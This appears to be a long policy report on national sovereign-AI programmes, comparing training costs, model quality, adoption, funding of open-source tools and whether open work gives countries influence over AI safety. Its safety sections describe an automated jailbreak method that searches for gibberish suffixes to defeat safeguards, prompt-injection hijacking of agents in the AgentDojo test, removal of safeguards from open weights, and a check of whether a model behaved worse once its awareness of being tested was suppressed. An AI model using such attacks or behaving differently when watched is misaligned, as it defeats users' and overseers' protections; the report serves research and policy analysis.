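The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps the broadest record of these programmes, the Sovereign AI Index. To qualify, a project needs government backing, an explicit link to national strategic interests, and substantial public investment in domestic computing, models or data. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* lists 184 projects as of June 2026: 59% for infrastructure, 32% for models and 9% for data.

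The number of projects is a poor measure of capacity because each project counts once, whatever its size. Abu Dhabi's $3.54 billion government cloud and a University of Cape Town computing centre with a grant of about $4.2 million each count as one entry. Investment is much more concentrated than the projects are. The Middle East and East Asia account for more than 80% of disclosed investment, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone for nearly two-thirds. These totals are uncertain because they combine money already spent with signed contracts and announced intentions. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) calls the spread of projects "broad but shallow": 67 countries have at least one, but 40% of them have only one.

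The share of infrastructure and model projects that disclose a foreign partner, usually an American one, has fallen from 69% to 63% since April 2026. Projects may be relying less on foreign partners, or they may be disclosing them less often. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects.

Consensus Drift found that 37 of 50 language-model projects in the January 2026 data had published their weights, 26 on permissive terms and 11 with restrictions. Six more had promised to publish. The entries list budgets, chips and licences, but not the number of users.

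### Two routes and what they cost

A country can train a model from scratch or adapt an existing one. Training from scratch requires collecting and filtering trillions of tokens of text, running small experiments to choose a design, and keeping thousands of chips working together for weeks. A team that adapts a model starts with one that can already handle grammar, facts and code. The team trains it further on text mostly in the national language, with enough English mixed in to preserve its existing abilities. Both approaches end with fine-tuning on sample questions and answers.

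A team adapting an open model can also change its tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. For their model Lapa, Ukrainian researchers replaced 80,000 entries in Gemma's vocabulary with Ukrainian ones. Ukrainian text then needed about a third fewer tokens, which makes Ukrainian answers cheaper to generate.

Singapore has both trained a model from scratch and adapted an existing one in its SEA-LION programme, which makes models for South-East Asian languages. In 2023 its engineers trained a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on 256 chips in 22 days. In 2024 they adapted Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 64 newer chips in two days. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the first run would cost about $270,000 and the second about $6,000. The second model was also better, because Meta had already trained Llama 3 on about 15 times as much text as Singapore used for its first model. The chips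 for these two runs were a very small part of the S$70 million Singapore budgeted for the wider programme, and data, staff and failed experiments cost far more.

Training a larger model from scratch costs millions of dollars in computing alone. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed Switzerland's Apertus with the national supercomputing centre. *Compliant by design*, from the Swiss academy of engineering sciences (SATW), reports that the team used more than 4,000 Nvidia chips for several months and that electricity alone cost over a million francs. Renting 4,000 chips for three months at $2 per chip per hour would cost about $17 million. South Korea's SK Telecom trained a model with 519 billion parameters, of which 33 billion are active for each token, in about 73 days on 1,024 to 1,536 chips. At the same rate, that would cost $3.6 million to $5.4 million.

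| Programme | Route | Parameters | Openness | Public support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Switzerland) | From scratch | 70 billion | Fully open | Months on a public supercomputer |
| Falcon (UAE) | From scratch | 180 billion (2023), later models smaller | Open-weight, often on custom terms | $300 million pledged to a foundation in 2024 |
| Sarvam (India) | Adapted Mistral, then from scratch | 24 billion, then 105 billion | Open-weight | Computing subsidy of about $12 million |
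| OpenEuroLLM (European Union) | From scratch | 9 billion | Fully open, with some data still to come | Total budget of €37.4 million, part-funded by the EU |
| SEA-LION (Singapore) | From scratch, then adapted Llama, Gemma and Qwen | Up to 70 billion | Open-weight | S$70 million |
| PLLuM (Poland) | Adapted Llama and Mistral models | Up to 70 billion | Open-weight, some versions non-commercial | About 14.5 million zloty for the first phase |
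| National model (Ukraine) | Adapting Gemma | In development | Depends partly on Google's terms | Joint work by the digital ministry and the mobile operator Kyivstar |

These sums are not comparable. For example, Singapore's covers several years and more than one kind of model, while the Swiss team used a computer the state had bought for science in general.

Models built from scratch can still draw on foreign work. OpenEuroLLM's first model closely follows the architecture of Alibaba's Qwen 3. In January 2026 South Korea's government dropped Naver, the country's largest internet company, from its national model competition after a dispute over Naver's use of a component with Qwen's weights. A government that wants independence from foreign models has to decide which parts to build itself. Copying a published design creates no continuing tie to its author, but reusing weights can bring in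 licence terms and hidden faults.

Most governments with a model project still adapt existing models, but a growing share are training their own from scratch. CNAS puts that share at about 40% of all model projects, although it also counts 21 such projects out of roughly 63, which is a third. CNAS attributes the growth to fear of losing access to foreign suppliers.

### How good are the models?

CNAS says that all the models trained from scratch lag far behind the frontier, and about two-thirds of them have fewer than 70 billion parameters. At roughly six computing operations per parameter per token, training OpenEuroLLM's model took about 5.5 × 10²³ operations, and training the larger Apertus model, including its 2026 update, took about 7 × 10²⁴. The threshold in China's draft export catalogue is 10²⁶ operations, some 14 times the Apertus figure and 180 times OpenEuroLLM's. Woodward and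 Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading models grows two to three and a half times a year. At that rate, leading models would cost 8 to 43 times as much relative to a programme's fixed budget after three years.

Falcon, the United Arab Emirates' family of open models, shows how quickly a large investment can lose its value. In September 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi published Falcon 180B, which was then the largest open-weight language model and led Hugging Face's ranking. Training it took about 7 million chip-hours, or $14 million at $2 an hour. Seven months later Meta published a Llama 3 model that did better on common benchmarks with fewer than half the parameters. The institute turned to much smaller models, which cost less to train and which more people can run.

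Developers' own test results are more flattering. OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B*, which announced the project's first model in December 2026, ranks that model among the strongest of the open models it compared on multilingual tests. It also calls the model broadly competitive in English with fully open models of similar size, a group that excludes Qwen, Gemma and every other model whose training data are secret. SEA-LION has led its size class on a benchmark for South-East Asian languages that its own programme helped to create. The benchmark is useful because few foreign developers test these languages, but results from an independent evaluator would be more convincing.

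The best outside evidence concerns Apertus. *Apertus tested*, an article in the German technology publication heise online, judged that the first version could not compete with the best models of the time. Liip, a Swiss web company, has since scored Apertus on questions from real users, alongside the OpenAI models that run Liip's production service.

| Average scores from Liip | First half of 2026 | July and August 2026 |
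|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4.44 (GPT-4o-mini) | 4.81 (GPT-5.6 Luna) |
| Apertus | 3.73 (version 1.0) | 3.99 (version 1.5) |
| Difference | 0.71 | 0.82 |

Apertus improved on this measure but still fell slightly further behind. On a stricter measure, which Liip's *Apertus 1.5 first impressions from using Switzerland’s updated AI model* emphasises, the gap shrank from 30 percentage points to 27. The samples for the newer models are small (287 and 216 answers), so neither change should carry much weight. Apertus 1.5's faithfulness score is more worrying for a health ministry, at 0.56 compared with 0.84 for GPT-5.6 Luna. Faithfulness normally measures how closely an answer sticks to the documents supplied with the question. If a vaccination chatbot strayed from the clinical guidelines that often, a person would need to check its answers.

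A weaker model can still be good enough for a narrow job. The Swiss canton of Ticino fine-tuned Apertus to translate confidential documents, and CNAS reports that the fine-tuned model does this better than Meta's Llama Scout. Scout dates from April 2025 and was never among the best models, so outperforming it is not a demanding test. But the fine-tuned model met the canton's need for a translator it could run on its own machines.

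### Who uses them?

Ibrahim (2026) reports in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that Apertus passed four million downloads in its first year. By comparison, Hugging Face counted more than two billion downloads of Qwen models in about eight months of 2026. Some early users called Apertus "unusable", probably in part because they expected a Swiss ChatGPT, whereas the developers had built a model for others to build applications on.

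In January 2025 the publicly supported OpenLLM-France project put its fully open model, Lucie, online as a chatbot. Users got nonsense about cows' eggs and wrong answers to simple sums, and the project took the chatbot down within days. It explained that Lucie was a research model that still lacked the later stages of training. OpenEuroLLM has been more careful, and warns that its first model has no safety training and should not be used as a chatbot without further work.

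India's Sarvam had trouble finding users. In May 2025, just after the government chose it to build a national model, the company published a 24-billion-parameter adaptation of a Mistral model. An investor pointed out that it had 23 downloads after two days. Early downloads are a crude measure of use, and Sarvam also sells services directly to companies and state governments. The company later trained models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters from scratch on subsidised chips, and presented them at the Delhi AI summit in February 2026.

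Other governments' choices are a harder test, because a government that adapts a model has looked at the alternatives. Consensus Drift counted 36 uses of a base model across the national projects that disclose one. Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper account for 35 of them, so at most one can be the UAE's Falcon, although the UAE had been publishing models longer than almost any other government. Another Emirati team built a prominent reasoning model, K2 Think, on Qwen in 2025, then replaced it with a version built on its own base model.

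SEA-LION has done better at passing its work on. The Indonesian companies GoTo and Indosat built on its models to create Sahabat-AI, which serves Indonesian and regional languages such as Javanese. They benefited from Singapore's data and tests without repeating the work.

Poland's PLLuM probably has the clearest route to ordinary citizens. The digital ministry chose it for an assistant in mObywatel, the government's app for identity documents and public services, and the city of Gdynia tried it in its offices. The developers trained some versions on about 150 billion tokens of Polish text, but could release those only for non-commercial use because of rights in the texts. The versions that companies may use were trained on only about a fifth as much Polish text. This weakens the economic case for the programme, because a Polish software firm cannot legally sell a service based on the best-trained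 versions its taxes paid for.

### Keeping a model up to date

Updating an existing model takes much less computing than training a new one from scratch. Apertus 1.5 appeared on 24 July 2026, less than eleven months after the original. According to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland*, the developers continued training the original weights, using 2 trillion more tokens for the 70-billion-parameter model and 4 trillion for the smaller one. The first version had used 15 trillion, so the update to the larger model took about 13% of the original computing. CSCS (2026), the Swiss supercomputing centre, says more updates will follow over the coming years.

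The Apertus team has also found a source of user feedback, which open developers usually lack. In September 2026 it agreed with Proton, a Swiss company known for encrypted email, to receive ratings that users of Proton's assistant Lumo choose to share (Netzwoche, *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen*, 2026). How much this helps depends on how many users share their ratings.

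A team that adapts an existing model gets most of its improvements from the base model's developer. When a better base model appears, the team repeats the adaptation with the same texts and tests, which took days of computing for SEA-LION's early models. This approach is vulnerable if developers stop releasing new open models. Meta's turn to closed models affects many programmes, because Llama is the base of 14 of the 25 projects whose base model CNAS could identify. For now, these programmes can switch to another model family with some extra work, as Singapore has.

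Adapting an existing open model is better on cost, time and quality for a country that needs a good chatbot next year. Training from scratch makes sense for a country that needs to know what is in the model, or that wants people able to build a successor if new open base models stop being available. Small from-scratch programmes provide that knowledge at low cost but give little protection against losing access to new base models, since a country in that position would want something far stronger than a 9-billion-parameter model.

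### Britain's model is not yet an open one

The British start-up Cosine is training Lumen Sovereign, a model due at the end of 2026, on the public supercomputer Isambard-AI. The government's £500 million Sovereign AI programme is providing the computing. FinTech Global's *Cosine builds UK’s first sovereign frontier AI model* (2026) lists BT, Lloyds, NatWest and BAE Systems among the organisations that have signed memoranda to help design the model. Such memoranda do not normally commit the signatories to buy.

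Cosine is building Lumen Sovereign from scratch on proprietary data from more than 30 kinds of regulated work, such as money-laundering investigations, according to The Next Web's *Britain's Cosine rallies BT, HSBC, and BAE*. Neither account describes the model as open-weight. If Cosine keeps the weights, British banks will have a domestic supplier that protects them from US government decisions, but they will still depend on Cosine. The project would then be a test of public support for a national company and would provide no evidence for or against open models.

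Britain's open-model work is smaller and mostly adapts foreign material. University College London leads UK-LLM, a project with Bangor University and Nvidia to make a model for English and Welsh. Only about 850,000 people speak Welsh, so there is little Welsh text to train on. *UK unveils Sovereign AI collaboration designed for its languages and public services* describes how the team used gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-R1 to translate more than 30 million entries of Nvidia's training data into Welsh. This is a cheap way to serve a language that no commercial developer would prioritise. However, any systematic mistakes in the translations will pass into the new model.

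In December 2026 Literal Labs, a company in Newcastle, presented Whittle, a 9-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 in which each weight can take only three values. Each weight therefore needs about 1.6 bits, compared with 16 in a typical model, which shrinks the file from 18 gigabytes to about 2. Business Matters' *Newcastle AI lab Literal Labs shrinks Alibaba model to 2GB with Whittle* (2026) reports the company's claim that the model is also six times as energy-efficient as the original. If its answers remain good enough, a clinic could run it on an ordinary laptop instead of imported data-centre chips.

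### Paying for tools

Some governments fund open-source tools as well as models, or instead of them. Tools stay useful for longer. Researchers rarely use a language model from 2023 now, but data scientists still widely use scikit-learn, a free library for statistical prediction that dates from 2007. A hospital might use it to predict which patients will miss an appointment, a job for which a language model would be slow and expensive. Inria, France's public research institute for computing, took over leadership of the project in 2010 and employed several of the main developers. France has since backed Probabl, an Inria spin-off that sells services related to scikit-learn, so that the library's upkeep does not depend entirely on research grants.

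Germany created the Sovereign Tech Fund in 2022, after a flaw in Log4j, a small logging program maintained by volunteers, exposed computers all over the world. Now called the Sovereign Tech Agency, it looks for widely used software components with too few maintainers and pays for specific work, such as security fixes, tests and documentation. It has put more than €20 million into about 60 technologies, including Log4j and OpenBLAS, which does the matrix arithmetic for scikit-learn and much other scientific software.

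The European Union has financed open-source development mainly through research programmes, which fund new projects more readily than repairs to old ones. In 2024 the Commission left out of its draft funding plans the Next Generation Internet initiative, which had given small grants to hundreds of open projects, and developers protested. In January 2026 it began consulting on a broader open-source strategy and acknowledged that research funding alone had not been enough to help projects grow. France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands have set up a joint body for shared digital infrastructure.

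Britain's support for tools is tiny compared with its spending on AI capacity. In June 2026 its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced a fund for open-source developers with just over £500,000 of computing, according to *New backing for open source AI builders*. That is about a thousandth of the Sovereign AI programme. (Britain also publishes safety-testing software, which the next section covers.)

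Tools have the same economic drawback as open models, since American and Chinese companies can use OpenBLAS without paying Germany. But funding them costs little, and a government that runs its own AI relies on this software. The main developers of llama.cpp joined Hugging Face in February 2026 and so now work for Nvidia. Anyone can still copy and change the program for free, but a public fund could have paid several of its developers for years for the cost of one modest training run.

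### Are skilled people the lasting product?

Supporters of national programmes often answer criticism of a model's quality by saying that building it trained specialists. SATW presents Apertus partly as a way to do this, and notes that few students anywhere get to work on a modern language model. Training specialists is a reason a government might sensibly pay for a model that is out of date within a year. But the same argument could be used to defend almost any failed project, since almost all of them train somebody.

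The strongest example in favour of national open-model programmes is BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters that an international group of researchers published in 2022. They trained it on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, with a computing grant worth about €3 million. BLOOM is now obsolete and few people use it, but at least three of the 18 people who signed the paper on Mistral's first model in 2023 had worked on BLOOM. The public project thus helped to staff Europe's leading AI developer, though Mistral's three founders had learned their trade at American companies.

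The UAE's Falcon programme suggests the opposite. Several of its main contributors worked for a French company, LightOn, and three of them then founded a start-up, Adaptive ML, in Paris. France therefore gained a company whose founders had got much of their experience on work the UAE paid for. The UAE did keep other staff, and its later models suggest that they were a capable team.

A handful of careers is too little evidence to settle the question. A programme could gather much better evidence by recording everyone who worked on it for at least six months and checking, three and five years later, where they live and what they do. Many of these engineers would have found good AI jobs anyway, so the programme should also follow similar applicants who narrowly missed a place. The programme's contribution is the difference between the two groups in how many stay in the country and work on demanding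 AI systems.

Such data would also allow a rough estimate of the cost per additional expert. If OpenEuroLLM's €37.4 million left Europe with 150 more people who can train large models than it would otherwise have had, each would have cost about €250,000. That is similar to the full cost of a doctorate in some European countries, and Europe would also have the models. If the programme added only 15 people, each would have cost about €2.5 million, and scholarships or higher salaries would be a better use of the money.

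A quicker test is whether a team's second model takes less time and help than its first. The signs are mildly encouraging. The Swiss team released an update within a year, and OpenEuroLLM has moved on to training a model with 32 billion parameters. But published methods and better chips make a second model easier for any team, so a fair test would compare the team's second model with newcomers' first models started at the same time.

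A shortage of skilled people may be holding many programmes back. Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance found that many national AI efforts lack both technical expertise and clear funding. Yet the CNAS index has categories for infrastructure, models and data but none for people, and 80% of new projects in the first half of 2026 involved infrastructure. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), however, treats talent as a separate kind of AI sovereignty. A government that believes trained people are the lasting benefit of its programme should be able to report how many it has trained and how many have stayed.

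## Can open-source work give a country influence over global AI safety?

Frontier developers have little use for another country's national language model, but they use other countries' tests and tools. Advocates of open-source AI hope that providing these can give a country a say in how safe the most powerful models are. The best evidence of influence would be a developer in another country taking a step it would not otherwise have taken, such as running a new test, fixing a fault or delaying a release. Downloads, signatures and memberships are easier to count but are much weaker evidence.

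### Inspect

Inspect is a free program for testing language models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote it for its own evaluations and published it in May 2024. A tester supplies a set of tasks, a procedure for the model to follow and a rule for scoring the results. To test whether a model can hack, for example, the tester might give it forty programs with known flaws, let it run commands inside a sandbox (an isolated computer), and count how many it breaks into. Inspect records every step, so someone else can repeat the test on a different model. The health ministry could use it to put its vaccination questions to several chatbots.

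Six months after Inspect's release, more than 50 people had contributed code, including, according to AISI, staff of other countries' safety institutes and of frontier laboratories. By June 2026 there were more than 240 contributors, and a companion collection offered over 200 ready-made evaluations. Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests models for dangerous behaviour, tried Inspect for three months, then abandoned its own software, citing "features which would take us months to build ourselves". METR, an American evaluator, built its testing platform on Inspect. Both have tested models for frontier laboratories, so Inspect has reached those laboratories partly through them.

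AISI also says that other government institutions use Inspect, without naming any. The US government's AI safety institute, now CAISI, is one of them. In January 2025 it published an Inspect version of a Swiss security test. AISI has since released a guide to the rest of its testing equipment, including how to isolate untrusted code and host the largest open-weight models, to help other governments set up their own institutes more quickly.

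Petri, which Anthropic published in October 2025, is the clearest case of a frontier developer building on Inspect. To use it, a researcher describes a situation in ordinary language, such as an AI employee discovering fraud. One AI model plays everyone else in the scene while the model under test responds, and another model scores the transcript for deception and other bad behaviour. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits* reports that Petri is based on Inspect, and that Anthropic had already used Petri to evaluate Claude 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and in joint work with OpenAI. By January 2026 AISI was using Petri in its own research, according to Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026).

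A British government tool has therefore become part of how an American company examines its models before selling them. But Anthropic would almost certainly have audited Claude without Inspect, using its own software. Inspect probably saved it time and made its tests easier for outsiders to repeat. AISI has no say in what Anthropic uses the tool to test for, or in how the company responds to bad results.

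### Research that needs the weights

Some safety experiments can't be done through an API because they require researchers to look inside a model or calculate exactly how a small change to its input would affect its output. Researchers outside the frontier labs do this work on open models, and the labs have adopted some of their results.

In July 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, published an automatic method for defeating language models' safeguards. They started by adding a string of arbitrary tokens to a harmful request. They then used the weights of an open model, Vicuna, to estimate which replacement tokens would make it more likely to begin its answer with "Sure, here is". They tried the most promising replacements, kept the best one and repeated the process hundreds of times. The finished strings looked like gibberish. They also worked on closed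 models, whose weights the researchers could not inspect, often succeeding against ChatGPT and Google's Bard but rarely against Claude 2. The researchers warned the companies before publishing, and the companies blocked those particular strings.

That changed what developers did, but only narrowly, because the same method could produce new strings. One of the researchers, Zico Kolter, gained more direct influence when he joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and became chair of its safety committee, which can delay a release.

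Research on how models represent ideas has had a broader effect. A single artificial neuron may respond to several unrelated things, such as legal language and the colour red, so reading neurons one at a time reveals little. In September 2023 Hoagy Cunningham, Aidan Ewart and colleagues trained a second, smaller network to rewrite the internal activity of Pythia, a fully open model, as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Many entries each matched one recognisable idea. Anthropic published similar results on a small model of its own a few weeks later, and in 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI each applied the method to a commercial model. When Anthropic assessed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it looked for internal signs that the model had detected it was being tested, suppressed them, and checked whether the model then behaved worse.

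It is hard to say how much of this was due to open models, because Anthropic had been working on the method independently and might have reached the same point alone. But open models let small groups, some in Britain, contribute early and check the laboratories' findings.

None of these researchers needed their own country to publish a model. Vicuna was adapted from Meta's LLaMA, and a laboratory in Nairobi can study Qwen as well as one in Hangzhou can. A government can therefore encourage such research by funding researchers and computing time. AISI's grant programme, the Alignment Project, had £27 million for 60 projects by February 2026, or about £450,000 each. AISI also uses open models to study how developers could make them harder to misuse, which the next section covers.

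### Benchmarks and defaults

In 2024, researchers at ETH Zurich and their colleagues published AgentDojo, the test that the American institute adapted. It puts an AI agent in a simulated office with email, a calendar and a bank account, and hides an attacker's instructions in the material the agent reads. The agent passes if it does what its user asked and ignores the attacker. With the original attacks, the institute hijacked a Claude model 11% of the time. New attacks it developed with British help worked 81% of the time, so an old benchmark can make a model look much safer than it is.

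AISI helped to create a companion test, AgentHarm, in which the user asks for something criminal. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, reported Grok 4's scores on both. It had drawn criticism for releasing the model about six weeks earlier without a safety report. Free, respected tests probably made the report easier to produce, and they allowed readers to compare Grok with other models. But xAI chose which tests to report and had already put the model on sale.

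A country can also shape technology without a treaty or a large market, by creating something that others copy because it is convenient. France's scikit-learn library has more than 3.8 billion downloads, according to the Tony Blair Institute. It uses the same few commands for very different statistical methods, and Nvidia copied those commands in its own library so that existing programs would run on its chips with few changes.

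The institute wants governments to have regulators write open benchmarks for safety and quality in their own sectors and agree on them with regulators abroad. For instance, a hospital regulator could publish a test of whether a model invents drug doses. If ten countries required it, developers would have a reason to run it during training. So far this is mostly a plan. AISI and its counterparts abroad have tested AI agents together and met in Seoul in July 2026 to work on common methods, but their recommendations do not bind developers.

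Producer states can set defaults too, and they start with more users. Anthropic created the Model Context Protocol, the shared standard that the Tony Blair Institute recommends, and later gave it to the Linux Foundation. Chinese models also influence American ones through training. *The best AI you can own is Chinese* (Ferrari, 2026) notes that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to train its open model Inkling. Any behaviours that Inkling picked up from Kimi will pass to the versions of Inkling that other firms adapt.

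Zweifel-Keegan (2026) argues in *A view from DC* that the long-term winners of technological revolutions are always those who set the winning standards. Scikit-learn is a partial counterexample, since France set a standard but most of the money went elsewhere. Even so, a country may only need others to copy its work to gain influence over AI safety.

### Two diplomatic texts

In July 2026 China hosted two meetings that put open-source AI into diplomatic agreements. On 16 July, 29 countries signed an agreement establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. A week later, in Chengdu, ministers from the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), whose 21 members include the United States and China, issued a joint statement on digital technology and AI.

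| | WAICO agreement | Chengdu Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | A treaty, which takes effect after three ratifications | A ministerial statement with no legal force |
| Open source | The organisation should encourage joint work on an open-source ecosystem | Ministers encourage support for open-source models with strong security assurance |
| Safety | Members should address risks together and coordinate rules and technical standards, for civilian AI only | Ministers encourage voluntary exchanges of good practice |
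| Firm obligations | Annual contributions; a year's notice to leave | None |

The table's account of the WAICO agreement comes from Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean. It describes no obligation for members to publish models, test them or accept inspections. The council decides by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds vote with at least two-thirds of members present. WAICO had 38 founding members by November, according to Yicai. If all ratify, 26 would have to attend and 18 votes could then carry a decision, so the other members could in principle outvote China.

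In practice China has a strong position in WAICO. It proposed the organisation, hosts it, and is the only member with leading AI developers. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reported that China was also the first to ratify, on 6 November. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37 members as of August, none of them in the G7 or the European Union. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, leaves open whether WAICO will give its members a real say or lead them to adopt Chinese standards.

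Magliveras thinks WAICO could eventually write binding principles and shape debates at the United Nations, where attempts to govern AI have produced little. Membership may attract middle powers because it offers a seat beside the government that has authority over the strongest open-model developers. The value of that seat depends on what Beijing allows the council to discuss. China's commerce ministry drafted the export catalogue described earlier, which could decide whether members keep getting new open models, and WAICO has no formal part in that decision. The Chinese foreign ministry says the organisation will concentrate on practical cooperation and training for developing countries. That may be useful to them, but it would not by itself give them influence over how Moonshot tests its next model.

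The Chengdu Statement commits its signatories to even less. In its one paragraph on open source, APEC (2026) "encourages" members to support secure open-source projects and work with open-source communities, while respecting intellectual property. The ministers had good reason to acknowledge elsewhere that members have different AI policies, since American officials were accusing Moonshot of copying American models that same month. SESEC's *China Hosts 2026 APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting* describes the statement as a step towards coordinating technical standards. The evidence so far shows only that Washington and Beijing both accepted a sentence in favour of open models, with no sign that either text has changed what developers do.

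### The threat to buy elsewhere

A customer with a good alternative can ask for better terms. Ferrari reports that in June 2026 even Microsoft, OpenAI's long-standing partner, was considering running one of its AI agents on a version of DeepSeek V4, which it would adapt and host itself, to save money. American executives worried that the cut-off of Fable that month would make foreign governments less willing to buy American AI, according to a Politico report that Zweifel-Keegan cites.

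These cases concern price and reliable access. Using the same power to obtain better safety testing is more difficult, for two reasons.

One is the size of the purchase. The service for 100,000 officials costed earlier would bring Anthropic about $18 million a year, or 0.04% of its annual sales rate in May 2026, and no company would change its training for that. Twenty governments with a million users each would spend $3.6 billion a year, nearly 8% of that sales rate, and a developer would take their wishes seriously. This is the Tony Blair Institute's argument for buying jointly on the basis of common tests. A shared test would also cost a developer much less to satisfy than twenty national ones.

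The other difficulty is that if a government threatens to switch to an open model unless a closed developer does more testing, the developer may doubt the threat, because the open model may well have had less. The threat is more believable when the complaint is that a closed model refuses too much. Hugging Face's staff turned to GLM 5.2 for that reason. Competition from open models could therefore push closed developers to loosen their safeguards, which would be sensible in some cases and dangerous in others. A government that wanted tighter safeguards would have to write its safety tests into the contract and apply them to open models too.

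### Influence without openness

AISI's most direct influence on frontier developers comes from access they give it in private. By the end of 2025 it had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) describes biological-weapons tests with OpenAI and Anthropic that found dozens of weaknesses in their safeguards, including jailbreaks that worked on many kinds of request. Beaumont says AISI worked with developers to fix faults like these, though he directs the institute and so has an interest in presenting its work favourably. In 2026 AISI also began to test the systems that frontier companies use internally to monitor their AI agents, which an outsider with only open tools could not do.

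At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers promised governments early access to their models for testing. Britain published Inspect six months later, so the tool cannot explain the access. Britain also had advantages that a smaller country could not copy as easily as Inspect. It had given the institute's predecessor £100 million, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

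Private access is unreliable because the developer or its government can end it. Under the June 2026 directive, Anthropic would have needed a licence to give British evaluators Fable or Mythos. AISI was later able to test Mythos 5, but access to an open model doesn't carry this uncertainty.

The European Union has more influence over developers, because it can make safety work a condition of selling to about 450 million people. Under its AI Act, companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, or about $1.4 billion for Anthropic at its May 2026 sales rate. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the accompanying code of practice in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

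According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the number of companies with frontier safety frameworks, which set out tests and precautions for more capable models, more than doubled in 2025 to at least 12. Likely causes include European law and a promise that 16 companies made to Britain, South Korea and other governments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Some companies would have written frameworks anyway, and Anthropic published its first in 2023. Still, the evidence that laws and agreements with governments affect company policy is stronger than any evidence that open tools do. A drawback of regulation is that a company can keep a product out of Europe, as Meta did with some of its Llama models.

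Britain now wants a wider agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed on 30 November 2026 and the government hopes to secure during its G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The compact does not depend on open models. The G20 includes both producer states and five WAICO members (China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa), so an agreement there would reach further than WAICO alone. The compact is still a proposal, however, and the G20 cannot enforce its agreements.

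### Who decides what gets built?

Sceptics argue that open-source work doesn't change who makes the important decisions. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and a few Chinese companies still decide which models to train, how much risk to accept and when to release them. Other countries can offer these companies better tests, but the companies can ignore the results.

The record from 2024 to 2026 mostly supports the sceptics. Anthropic used Inspect and xAI reported AgentDojo results, but both did so voluntarily. No frontier developer is publicly known to have cancelled or delayed a model because of a result from another country's open tool. Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights only days after AISI and CAISI published their assessment of its hacking abilities. This is weaker evidence for the sceptics than it looks, because the evaluators had found K3 well behind the best closed models, which gave Moonshot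 little reason to wait.

Supporters of open work can reply that developers need outsiders to believe their safety claims. Anthropic's handling of Petri is good evidence for this. The company transferred the tool to Meridian Labs, a non-profit founded by Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire, so that people would see its results as "neutral and credible", in Anthropic's words. If a company cannot certify itself convincingly, whoever maintains the trusted tests has some power over it. That power is limited while the company can choose among tests, and would grow if large customers or regulators insisted on particular ones.

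They can also point out that developers behind the frontier matter too. Open models are a few months behind the frontier, and companies and governments worldwide build on them. In CAISI's tests, agents based on DeepSeek's models were easy to hijack in 2025, while GLM-5.2 resisted known attacks in 2026. The models come from different companies, and commercial customers may have demanded the improvement, so nobody can confidently credit it to published tests. But free tests make it easy for a developer in Beijing to find weaknesses like these before a foreign government does.

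On balance, open work has given countries some influence over how developers look for dangers, but very little over what they do when they find one. The first kind of influence is cheap enough that even a small country should want it. AgentDojo, for example, began with a university group, and within about a year an American government institute and a frontier company were using it. To influence what developers do about the dangers they find, a country needs something they cannot easily refuse, such as a law that applies to a large market. Open tests would make such a law easier to enforce, because the regulator, the company and outside critics could all run them and compare the results.

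## Do open releases make AI less safe?

A country can rely on an open model it has downloaded because nobody can recall the weights, but this also means nobody can recall a model that turns out to help people build weapons. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) calls open release "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never close an open one. The framework has some credibility because Z.ai, whose GLM models are among the strongest open ones, wrote it with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety.

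### What a developer gives up by publishing

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can filter dangerous requests, close suspicious accounts, label the output as AI-generated and fix a fault for every user on the same day. Once it publishes the weights, all of this depends on whoever runs each copy. Users can also remove the safeguards trained into the model, cheaply and without much expertise. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of open models without safeguards, including hundreds based on OpenAI's gpt-oss. Licence terms are a weak substitute for these controls. *Beyond the Binary*, by the same three researchers, notes that the Chinese military allegedly used Meta's models even though Meta's licence forbade military use.

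Safeguards can also weaken by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data eroded a model's safety training. This is another reason for a health ministry to run its final tests after fine-tuning.

Their framework covers misuse and accidents but not the danger of people losing control of an AI system, because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes this danger worse. Most of the debate is about two kinds of misuse, cyberattacks and biological weapons.

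### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of an open release is how much more harm people could do with the model than without it. If a criminal can get the same help from a textbook or another model, the release adds little risk.

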